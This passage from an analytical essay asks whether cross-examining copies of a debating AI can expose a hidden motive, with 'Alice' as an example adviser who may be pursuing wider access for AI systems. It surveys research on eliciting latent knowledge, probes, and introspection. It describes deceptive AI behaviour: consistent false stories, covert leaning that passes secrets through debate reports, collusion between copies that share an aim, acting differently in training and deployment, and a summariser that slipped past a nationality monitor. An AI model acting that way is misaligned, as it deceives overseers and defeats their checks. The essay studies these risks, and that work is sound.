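The split doesn't show which answers are false. If the six copies are right, Alice would have followed the price, so her account can still be true, and the other four misjudged or misreported what she would do. If the four are right, cost is not her only reason, but the other reason could be A's reliability or a habit from training as easily as access. The majority answer isn't necessarily the true one, because a liar's copies might mostly repeat the official story and only occasionally tell the truth.

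A defender of this view can answer that the judge only needs to know which debater to vote against, not which answer is false. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads anyone. If a perfectly honest debater's copies would never conflict, and Alice's do, then Bob must be the honest one. He wins, and what he said about access is true as well. A contradiction could therefore establish as much as a witness to Alice's motive would.

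That argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about honesty. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be false, and they defend it as a device for training. They need judges to prefer honest play to any dishonest strategy more than half the time, because honesty is then the best way to play, regardless of how judges rule when both debaters are lying.

The firm has a different problem, because it wants to know about one piece of advice from one model. Barnes told Filan that running a single debate would give no particular reason to believe the answer, since the method is meant to work by training the model over many debates. Bob may have invented the charge about access, and a contradiction in Alice's answers does not make him honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) similarly objects that debate in general assumes the two models are equally able and one of them is truthful.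 It says this may not be realistic and looks for methods that need only one model.

The assumption could cause trouble even in training. Barnes and colleagues worried that if judges reliably favour only complete honesty, a model that lies a little less than before may get no credit and so may never learn to be honest. A commenter suggested that contradictions could supply an incentive to lie less. When both debaters lie, the one that lies more blatantly will usually be the first to say something its opponent can expose, so it will lose more often. This seems plausible, but the commenter noted that it depends on how much judges reward a debater for being right about irrelevant points. A debater caught out on such a point will start to argue that it doesn't matter.

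### What the argument takes for granted

The copies must not be able to communicate, or they could agree on a story. This is easy to arrange with language models, because the operator can run each copy separately. But a copy can still learn something from Bob's question. If she hears about a 10% cut in the price of B, she may guess that somebody doubts her story about cost. Copies of the same model may also arrive at the same lie without communicating.

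Bob needs to predict what the copies will say, though less than the honest debater did in the long computation. Prediction was essential there because the record contained about 10¹⁸ bits and the debater couldn't ask for them all. Only so many questions about Alice's advice are worth asking, and Bob can try them, but he would still have to think of the revealing ones.

A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' writeup explained why two copies of a model might not know the same things. He imagined competing against a copy of himself, with a separate puzzle for each of them to solve first. He would spend all his time on his own puzzle and learn nothing about the other, even if he could see it and follow the copy's thoughts.

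The reply was that a single model would do the thinking for both debaters, with either two output modules or one that speaks for each side in turn. The person replying was fairly uncertain about this, but less so than about whether anything along these lines would work at all. That is a fair answer for a research proposal, but it is much less useful to a firm that runs Alice and Bob as separate, ordinary language models. Bob could then have the same weights as Alice and still lack access to what she worked out before giving her advice.

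Prediction causes another problem when it works. A dishonest debater wants its answers to match those of its own copies and to surprise its opponent, but the opponent is a copy too. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they cannot coordinate secretly. Barnes and colleagues thought the cross-examination game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. This is a problem for an argument that depends on optimal play, and they expected it might make training unstable.

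The argument also works only if Alice's false account is incomplete when the operator freezes the copy. If she has already decided to say that she would recommend B whenever B was cheaper, every copy can say so, and no number of repetitions will produce a contradiction. Preparing in advance wouldn't help the liar in the iceberg debate or the long computation, because the completed story would contain a wrong step that the judge could check. But a completed story about Alice's motives might be false without containing any such step.

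## The view that a false account can be perfectly consistent

A sceptic about cross-examination would say that consistent answers don't prove that an account is true, because the copies of the debater may all be basing their answers on the same false story.

### Four points and three colours

The sceptic can draw on the same mathematics as the hopeful view. Proofs with separated provers, which inspired the NEXP result, rely on more than comparing answers. *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple example devised by Cleve, Høyer, Toner and Watrous. Two provers claim they can colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A verifier keeps them apart and asks each for the colour of one point. Their answers must match when it asks both about the same point and differ when it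 asks about two joined points.

Suppose a graph has four points, with a line joining every pair, making six lines. The claim that three colours are enough is false for this graph, because two points must share a colour and every two points are joined. But the provers can agree beforehand that point 1 is red, 2 is green, 3 is blue and 4 is red, and they will then pass every same-point comparison. The verifier can expose the lie only by asking about points 1 and 4, which a random choice of line does with probability 1/6. Any other three-colouring also gives the two ends of at least one line the same colour, so the chance is never lower, even if the provers agree on a new colouring before each check. After 30 random line checks, the verifier has caught them with probability at least 1 − (5/6)³⁰, or about 99.6%.

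The verifier still needs the comparisons, because without them one prover could answer "red" to everything and the other "blue", and they would pass every line check. Comparing answers about the same point forces the provers to answer as if from one fixed list. If the verifier tosses a coin to choose the type of test and then picks a point or a line at random, the chance of catching provers who share a single list can be as low as one in twelve. The chance is at least one in eight if their lists differ at even one point, so the liars' best strategy in this game is to be perfectly consistent.

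Alice's copies are in the position of the provers, and when Bob asks ten of them the same question, he is making same-point comparisons.

### The lines for a motive claim

A line in the graph stands for a rule, already known to the judge, that connects two answers. Bob can find a few such rules for Alice, and they will catch a careless liar. If cost was her only reason and a 10% cut would make B cheaper, she would have recommended B after the cut. If she has never seen the terms of either service, she shouldn't be able to describe them.

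No list of colours satisfies all six lines of the four-point graph, but Alice can satisfy every rule Bob could think of by giving the answers of an honest adviser who cared only about cost. Such an adviser might have written the same recommendation, word for word, so her answers have to pass under any fair set of rules, even when Alice gives them. No test of the answers alone can distinguish the two. The judge can find out that the graph has no valid colouring by studying it, but studying the recommendation won't reveal Alice's motive, because the text looks the same whichever motive produced it.

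The hopeful side could still argue that training will favour honesty, because imitating an honest adviser takes more work than being one.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines that hope at length for a related problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A burglar might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe when it is gone, and the predictor would have to account for this to forecast the video correctly. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening.

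People can only mark the reporter's answers in situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would get full marks. One, the direct translator, reports what the predictor has computed. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when the developers most need the truth.

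One remedy Christiano and colleagues considered was to penalize inconsistencies across situations. If two burglaries are almost identical, except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other, a human simulator reports tampering only in the first. A person who compares the two answers may get suspicious.

A subtler check uses probabilities. Suppose a harmless-looking action helps a burglar tamper with the camera. After that action, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the vault stops the burglar at 1%, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know what the action does would consider these two explanations for a safe-looking diamond equally likely. The human simulator therefore gives each explanation 25%. It gives only 0.5% to both being true, although two independent events with those chances would coincide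 about 6% of the time. This odd pattern comes from how the person reasons, not from anything in the vault, and the developers could penalize it.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could learn to play a "look consistent game". It would start from the human simulator's answers, search for events that seem suspiciously linked, and adjust the answers until the pattern disappears. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

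Christiano and colleagues are less sure that cheating would be easy. The reporter has to know where people go wrong to adjust its answers in the right direction, and finding out might mean running the enormous predictor many times, which could take more computation than telling the truth. They suggest that the reporter could manage with a model only twice as large as a person's, even if the predictor were a trillion times larger. Such a model would presumably miss the tricks that only the predictor understands, so some odd patterns would remain. They call their argument "very far from watertight". It gives good reason not to rely on consistency, but it leaves open whether some check could make honesty take less computation than cheating.

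Alice's case is harder than the diamond's in one respect, because somebody could in principle open the vault and look for the diamond, but nobody can check Alice's reason by looking. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses questions about objective facts in the outside world, and deliberately avoids questions about what an AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

### Later attempts

Most later work has strengthened the objection. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did their work, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward without being truthful by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

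*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) took a more hopeful line. Its method searches a model's activations for something that behaves like truth, on the assumption that truth has consistency properties which few other features share. If a model thinks that "yes" is the right answer to a question with probability 0.9, for instance, it should give "no" 0.1. The method trains a probe to assign probabilities p(yes) and p(no) so as to minimize, over many questions,

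[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 when a question has an even number of words and "no" a probability of 1 when the number is odd. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on the correct answers.

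The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which ones the method finds. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes learned to tell the two added words apart perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included a fictional expert's opinion, and the probes learned that opinion instead of what the review said. Looking inside Alice therefore won't help Bob much if consistency is his only guide to what he has found.

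In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when the feedback during training is perfect. In their example, an AI learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and it will then misjudge later code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot. They call such a system an evaluation simulator.

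The theorem assumes that training does not favor any one of several systems that perform equally well, and that the evaluator would make mistakes on some cases outside training. Under those conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator, though it need not. If the evaluator already makes mistakes during training, and the AI can learn their pattern, every fully capable system will be a simulator. The theorem also covers only questions about facts that the AI and its developers describe in the same terms, which may not be true of Alice's reasons. Even so, it seems clear that a judge who rewards consistent accounts may train Alice to give whatever account that judge would find consistent.

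### Winning correctly while serving a hidden aim

A debater can also serve a hidden aim without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Holland, Zhu and Xue, gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater that wants people to blame poor maintenance can prove the bridge is unsafe by choosing true evidence that also hints at neglect. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also gets the impression the debater wanted to give.

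The paper proves that something similar can happen in a formal debate with cross-examination. One debater reports, at each step of a long computation, the probability that the next bit is 1. Its opponent can stop the debate and challenge a report, and the judge then checks that step by sampling, which may mean asking a person the same question many times. Because samples are noisy, the opponent has to allow a small margin of error.

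A debater can use this margin to pass on a secret by shifting every report slightly up if the secret is "yes" and slightly down if it is "no". As long as the shifts stay below an eighth of the margin, the debater's chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. The amount a reader can learn about the secret from the transcript grows with the number of steps multiplied by the square of the shift, until the secret is fully revealed. The reports don't contradict one another, since they are all shifted in the same direction.

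Holland, Zhu and Xue's remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over the last W reports as well as any single report. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady lean, so longer windows reveal smaller leans. The smallest lean that the check is sure to punish shrinks in proportion to 1/√W. Under this rule, an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose lean is above that threshold wins at most one time in 150.

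The protection is narrow and requires a lot of work from the judge. By the theorem's formula, the check needs a window of 256 rounds to catch a lean of an eighth of the margin, and the judge must take new samples for each round. A window of that length still misses smaller leans. A debater could presumably also escape detection by alternating the direction of its shifts in a pattern that its audience knew, because the shifts would cancel in the average too.

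This test compares the reports with the judge's own samples, not with one another for consistency across rounds. Without the samples, a debater that leaned the same way in all 256 rounds would look entirely consistent.

### When both debaters share the aim

The theorems in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* also assume that the opponent challenges honestly, but Bob might not. If he and Alice are copies of one model, he probably shares any hidden aim she has.

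If each copy of the model wants access only for itself, Bob has no reason to help Alice get it. But if the model wants systems like itself to have wider access, both debaters benefit when the firm picks service A, even though Bob's job is to argue against Alice.

The zero-sum reward doesn't remove this common interest, because the debaters may care about things besides winning. Suppose Bob values a win at 1 and wider access for models like him at v. He can get the win by exposing Alice or the access by keeping quiet, but not both, so he will keep quiet whenever v is greater than 1.

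The reward can change how the debaters develop during training. Whenever Bob happens to expose Alice, he wins, and training makes him more likely to do it again. A tacit agreement to keep quiet should therefore break down if the debaters sometimes depart from it by chance, but if they never do, training has no exposure to reinforce. A model that could tell training from real use might also expose its partner in training and protect it afterwards.

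In that case the firm would see a debate with no contradictions, because Bob never asked the questions that would have exposed any. The firm could guard against this by having a different model question Alice's copies or by asking some of the questions itself, but neither step would help if Alice already had a complete false story.

### Checks from outside the debate

A defender of cross-examination can accept that answers alone won't settle the matter, and look for facts outside the debate that Alice's story has to fit. The judge can verify these facts without trusting either debater, and they would serve the same purpose as the lines in the graph.

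Records of what Alice looked up are the easiest to use. If the operator logs every page she opens and a copy says she never saw the terms on permissions, a single log entry can prove the copy wrong, and the judge can read it in seconds. But the entry doesn't show that the page influenced her, and it is fairly weak evidence of her motives, since a careful adviser would read the permissions whatever she cared about. A log without that entry doesn't clear her either, because she might know about A's permissions from her training.

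Predicted choices are a closer test of her motive, because the operator can check them. Bob asks a copy which service she would recommend at various prices. The operator then gives a fresh copy the original documents with one price changed and sees what it recommends. Service A costs $36,000. If wider access is worth $3,000 to Alice, she will keep recommending A until B costs less than $33,000. A copy that keeps to the official account predicts that she would choose B at any price below $36,000. A trial with B at $34,200 proves this wrong, but a trial at $32,000 doesn't, because she would choose B either way. Bob doesn't know which prices would reveal her motive, so he has to try several, like the verifier choosing lines. If he ran six trials at $1,000 intervals from $30,500 to $35,500, three of them would expose her.

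Those trials would show that something other than cost mattered, but not what it was. To find out, the operator could keep B at $34,200 and change its terms so that it gave the same access as A. If Alice switched to B, access would be by far the most likely explanation. This works only if she doesn't recognize the altered documents as a test or read the whole case differently because of them.

By inspecting Alice's internals, the judge could in principle learn about the original decision itself. If the operator froze a copy just after the recommendation, Bob could use the transparency tools that Hubinger proposed in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* to examine the computation that led to the advice, and not only a later account of it. Similarly, the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. An honest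 reporter's answers fit together because they all describe what the predictor has worked out, whereas a human simulator's fit together because it searched for a consistent story. The two might look different inside even if every answer matched. Christiano and colleagues admitted they couldn't yet say precisely what counts as the "reason" for consistency.

Hubinger doubted whether debaters could learn to use the tools, since they would have to learn how to inspect another model, that doing so wins debates, and what to look for. Training them to catch deception also seemed to require deceptive models to practise on, which developers are trying not to create. This is less of a worry now that researchers build such models on purpose, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with Bird Labs. A harder problem seems to be that debate makes one side argue for a position it doesn't believe, so the tools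 would have to distinguish this assigned insincerity from a hidden aim. The judge would also still have to trust the tool, which was already a problem with probes.

In all three cases the evidence against Alice comes from outside her answers. The trial at $34,200 would undermine "cost was my only reason" even if Bob had never questioned a copy, because that statement implies that she would choose B. Questioning helps by establishing what she meant. Without it, she could say after the trial that she had meant cost among equally reliable services, and that B was less reliable. That excuse fails if a copy has already said that reliability played no part. Similarly, the same-point comparisons in the colouring game stop the provers from changing their colours to suit whichever line the verifier picks. If Bob has no trial, log or inspection to check the answers against, he can only compare them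 with each other, and a well-prepared Alice will pass that test.

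## The view that contradictions about motives are not evidence of lying

An honest debater could fail a test that a well-prepared liar passes. Six of Alice's ten copies said she would recommend B after a 10% price cut, and four said A. Even if some of those answers were false, they were lies only if the copies giving them believed they were false, and perhaps none did. Alice may have had no settled reason for her advice, or she may have had one that she couldn't identify. On this view, the judge learns little about Alice's honesty from the split, because an honest model could easily produce it.

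### A word that nobody has chosen

Some of the best support for this view comes from guessing games. A person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and sticks to it, but Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a language model in the same role makes up each answer to fit the ones before, without committing to an object. If the guesser gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits its answers. If it generates that reply again, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. The two replies contradict each other, but this doesn't show that the model lied about its object, because it never had one in mind.

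Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, proved that any model that reads only the public conversation has this problem. Suppose a game of hangman has reached "la_e" and the player guesses K. The host must say yes if it chose "lake" and no if it chose "lane". The transcript is the same in both cases, so a model that has only the transcript is equally likely to say yes in either case and can't guarantee the right answer in both. A reasoning model can pick a word in private, but standard chat interfaces discard its reasoning after each turn.

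Baldelli and colleagues tested this by copying a conversation partway through. One copy had to reveal the secret word, and each of the others had to say yes or no to one candidate. They ran the same test on models playing a patient with a hidden illness. Standard chat models failed whatever their size, but models with a private memory that lasted between turns answered consistently. One kind of failure was denying every candidate, which *Lying to Win* had counted as deception in a similar test.

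Alice's reason may be like the hidden word. Nobody asked her to settle on a reason before she gave her advice, so a copy may be working one out for the first time when Bob asks. Private notes that mentioned a reason would make the copies more consistent, but writing "A is cheaper" in them would not make price the cause of her advice.

This argument is weaker for motives that come from training. The model that learned to promote Bird Labs had that goal in its weights, so every copy with the same instructions would have had it too. If Alice also wants wider access because of her training, her copies share a settled motive, and the only doubt is whether they can report it.

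### Working out what a model wants

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives more general reasons for doubt. People explain behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and actions, and can often infer one of these from the other two. An animal usually wants to eat, mate, fight or flee, so an observer can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both its beliefs and its desires.

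A model's beliefs can also change with the text it reads. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that the instruction had apparently changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was not lying when it claimed to be Qwen, even though the claim would contradict what it says in other conversations. In the MASK benchmark's fictional scenarios, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

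Another difficulty is that a model in a conversation does little except talk, while the most convincing evidence of deception is an action that conflicts with a claimed belief. Conflicting statements are easy to find, but Smith and colleagues see no obvious way to tell which one the model really believes. They suggest studying models that act as agents. In Alice's case, this favours trials with altered prices over further questions, because choosing a service is closer to an action than explaining the choice is.

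Behaviour that misleads people may involve no plan to mislead them. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This might have been a plan or a reflex. Alice could have a similar reflex if her training rewarded advice that gave the model more permissions. She would then lean towards services that did this without considering access as a goal, and her statement that "cost was my only reason" would be sincere but false.

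*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) discusses using a model's statements about itself to investigate whether it has feelings or desires that matter morally. These statements are weaker evidence if the model contradicts itself when a question is repeated or reworded, for example by answering no to "Can you feel pain?" and yes to "Are you able to feel pain?" But a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" may well feel pain, and we would need other evidence to find out. Likewise, Alice may have an intention that some of her copies report and others deny, and their disagreement doesn't settle whether she does.

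Perez and Long add that conflicting answers may each be true in the context where the model gave them, because its state may depend on what someone has asked it to do. This is a good defence if Bob compares copies from different rounds, but a weaker one if all the copies come from the same point and get the same question. Those copies share the same context until each writes out its own reasoning before answering.

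### People who name the wrong reason

People also give false reasons without lying. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a stall where 52 passersby chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly.

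Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions with a theory about what would plausibly cause the choice, instead of looking back at what did. In another experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not seen the passage predicted nearly the same effect, so the readers' reports were no better than outsiders' guesses.

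These experiments don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes, and they think people are often right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings case tests knowledge of what causes a decision rather than introspection of the decision process itself. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help Alice much, because "cost was my only reason" is a claim about what caused her advice.

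The parallel also makes agreement among her copies less reassuring. The shoppers all made the same mistake about position, presumably because they shared ideas about why people choose stockings. Price is the obvious reason to prefer one records service over another, so ten copies might all say "cost" for that reason alone. Sincere mistakes, like prepared lies, can therefore produce a consistent false account.

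### Does the explanation draw on the decision?

The other two views assume that Alice's copies know her motive well enough to report it or hide it. But *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains an answer in a separate computation, after giving it. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever produced the answer. The model might build a plausible story from the answer alone.

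Suppose researchers know that some feature of the question changed a model's answer, but the model's explanation leaves it out. The feature may have had no effect on the explanation, or it may have affected the explanation without being named. Researchers can't tell which happened from the transcript, and *What Would Falsify It?* concludes that they have to examine the computation itself.

A fairly simple test of self-knowledge is whether a model can describe itself more accurately than an outsider who reads the same text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which the model has no such advantage. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But whatever the real setting, a model generally reports a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when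 told to write a "factual" sentence. A different model given the same prompt and sentence guesses the temperature just as well.

Zakharova makes a similar objection on philosophical grounds. She argues that a model's statements about itself are not genuine introspection, because the model bases them on public text, which could support a judgement about another system equally well. If she is right about Alice, Bob could learn as much by asking any good model to explain the transcript.

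Some models can describe their faults well without being any less subject to them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) collected 603 explanations from six leading models that had misjudged the ages of writers. Only four of the explanations blamed the text or the set-up. One model used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other, but it was also the model most influenced by the bias it described.

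This matters for how the judge treats a confession. If one copy of Alice says that wider access tempted her, it may only be giving the kind of admission that people expect from an AI system under questioning, especially if Bob's question mentioned access. Bob will still argue that the copy accidentally revealed the truth.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. It describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that it was using information those records didn't contain. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In some trials it named the concept. But Song and colleagues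 found that models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change, which is close to Bob's question about prices. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. The test is like asking Alice what would have to be different for her to recommend B, then checking whether that change has the effect she predicts. Capable models seem able to say what would change their answers often, which the stockings case would not lead us to expect.

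### Models with known preferences

The main obstacle to testing explanations is that nobody knows the model's real reasons. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, got around this by training preferences into a model. They used Qwen3-32B, a model with openly available weights, and trained it to choose between products on behalf of 100 invented characters. One of these was Gregor Samsa, who needed a washing machine. The right choice was the product with the higher score,

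U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

Each x is a feature of the product, such as noise or price, scaled from 0 to 1. Each p is a randomly chosen number for how much the character cares about that feature. The training showed the model which product to choose but never gave it the numbers.

Atkinson and colleagues then compared three sets of numbers: the ones they had picked, the ones that best explained the model's choices, and the ones the model gave when asked how heavily it had weighed each feature. They asked in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't work out the answer from its earlier choices. They never trained it to describe its preferences.

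| Saved version of the model | Correlation between its choices and the intended preferences | Correlation between its choices and its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1,000, the model acted on its preferences fairly well but described them badly. Nothing in the training rewarded it for hiding them, so these false reports were presumably not lies. This strongly supports the view that a model can lack access to its own motives. But by checkpoint 3,000 its descriptions were mostly accurate, so the problem isn't inherent in language models. In an earlier experiment with smaller versions of Qwen3, the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters chose well but tended to describe preferences opposite to their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues could not explain why.

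The researchers suspect that a preference has to be in the network's early layers for the parts that produce words to use it. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 gave markedly more accurate reports than training all of them. In a single run with the 32-billion-parameter model, letting it reason before answering also kept its reports comparatively accurate throughout training. That is encouraging for debaters that reason, but one run is limited evidence.

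Atkinson and colleagues next tested whether someone could recognise a faithful account without knowing the model's true preferences. For each of several new characters, they trained a small set of extra weights (an adapter) on top of the early checkpoint, and another on top of the late one. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late checkpoint described its preferences accurately. The faithful models all scored above 0.9 for accuracy of description, and the unfaithful ones below 0.3.

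For every model, they estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing a product and how much to describing the preferences, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. A faithful model's choices and its account of them seem to rely on some of the same parts of the adapter.

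A judge could not yet use this method to decide whether to believe Alice, because the two groups' scores overlap. If the scores followed bell curves with the reported spreads, a cut-off at 0.2 would reject about 30% of faithful models and accept about 12% of unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues say that their method separates groups, not individuals, and that a low score is only weak evidence against a model. They also note that a model could be a "correct confabulator", describing itself accurately through a process unconnected to its choices. The preferences tested were also simple ones belonging to fictional characters, which are quite different from an adviser's interest in its own access.

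These accuracy scores don't directly measure contradictions either. Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports for each character before comparing the average with the character's choices, so individual reports could have disagreed with each other even when the average was accurate.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Whether models have anything settled to report is a separate question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for a single belief behind many differently worded answers. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and how a social science experiment would turn out.

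Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts for each case. In some, the model had to estimate how likely something was, and in others it had to make a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then estimated one number between 0 and 1 from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. If the model had no stable belief about the case, the number would not predict those answers well.

For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where 50% is chance, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Allowing for a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable and more sensitive to wording. Their confidence often had to be higher for them to bet on something than to make an equivalent decision that the prompt described differently. This effect largely disappeared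 in the strongest model.

These results count against the idea that a model improvises its answers each time. But they concern beliefs about facts outside the model, and every copy can read a patient's blood tests in the prompt. Alice's documents list prices and permissions but not how much she cares about each. The method could perhaps be adapted to estimate how much weight she gives to access. Even then, the single number behind her answers might describe the story she had prepared instead of her real motive.

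Smolin and Wilder also ran an experiment that resembles questioning earlier copies. They had two mid-level models reason about a case several times and, after each piece of reasoning, asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had in its context. So two honest copies that reason separately can reach different beliefs, even with the same weights and documents.

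Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found something that behaves like a goal inside models writing computer code. When a model was about to start the next step of a task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, they could read that step from its activations. Readings taken three tokens (short pieces of text) ahead matched the model's next step about 90% of the time. Copying those activations into the model while it worked on a program in another language usually made it carry out the same step there. This is good evidence that a model can have a definite aim before it acts.

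They also propose that the model works out the goal again at each word, from the instructions and what it has already written, rather than carrying the goal forward. If this applies to Alice, a copy that answers Bob is reconstructing her aim from a context that now includes his question. Copies with the same context should usually reconstruct the same aim, but a leading question could change it. The evidence comes from coding tasks with the steps written in the prompt, so it offers little support for claims about a motive that nobody wrote down.

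### How honest copies can disagree

A model chooses its words partly at random, and this can affect its advice as well as its explanation. Suppose that when B costs $34,200, the model would recommend B in six runs out of ten and A in the other four. If each copy answers Bob's question by making the choice afresh, ten honest copies will split six to four on average. The complete answer would be "B, about 60% of the time", but Bob asked for one service. The operator can test whether random sampling explains the disagreement by running the case many times at that price.

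Randomness also causes a problem when Bob asks Alice why she chose A. If the original decision was close to a coin flip, nothing she considered fully explains it. One copy might mention price and another reliability, since both count in A's favour, even though the choice was partly chance.

A debater's reason for a recommendation can change during the debate. Suppose Alice first recommends A because it is cheaper. Two rounds later, Bob produces outage records, which show that B fails more often. An early copy of Alice says reliability played no part in her advice, while the live Alice says it is her main reason for preferring A. Both can be true, because the early copy is describing the original recommendation and the live Alice is describing what she thinks now.

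The conflict is more serious if the live Alice says that reliability was her main reason all along, but even then she could be sincere. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which writing essays against their own opinions changed people's minds. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. A model that has spent several rounds defending A might misdescribe its earlier reasons in the same way. Bob can rule out this explanation by comparing only copies restored to the same point.

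Copies can contradict each other without lying when a question has more than one meaning. Bob asks, "Did access play a part in your advice?" One copy takes this to mean whether she wanted access for herself, and says no. Another takes it to mean whether she read the access terms, as a careful adviser should, and says yes. Both are telling the truth. Even "Why did you recommend A?" can mean "What is the best case for A?" or "What caused you to recommend A?" The word "you" is ambiguous too, since one copy may answer as the firm's adviser and another as a language model that says it has no interests of its own.

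*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) provides some evidence that wording affects such reports. It changed how prompts framed a situation while keeping the model's functional state fixed, and the model's reports about its state changed. Bob can ask each copy what she took "access" to mean. If each meant wanting access for herself, their answers really do conflict. But a question of 200 characters leaves little room for definitions, and some questions about what a copy meant may have no precise answer. Smith and colleagues point out that when someone believes they left a keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

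### Treating Alice's answers as testimony

We usually rely on a witness who is in a position to know and has no strong reason to mislead us. Alice has a reason to mislead us, because her goal is to win the debate. Whether she is in a position to know depends on what Bob asks.

The debater's answers about what it did are the most useful. If its notes or the earlier transcript record that it compared the prices, every copy can read that record. If copies with the record disagree about whether the debater made the comparison, its lack of settled motives doesn't excuse the disagreement. A copy may still have misread the record, but the judge can check the record too.

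The debater's answers about what she would do in a different case deserve moderate weight if she is a capable model. The work on self-prediction and edited texts suggests that such models can predict, to some extent, how their decisions would change. The judge should treat these answers as predictions, and the operator can test them by running the different case if much depends on them.

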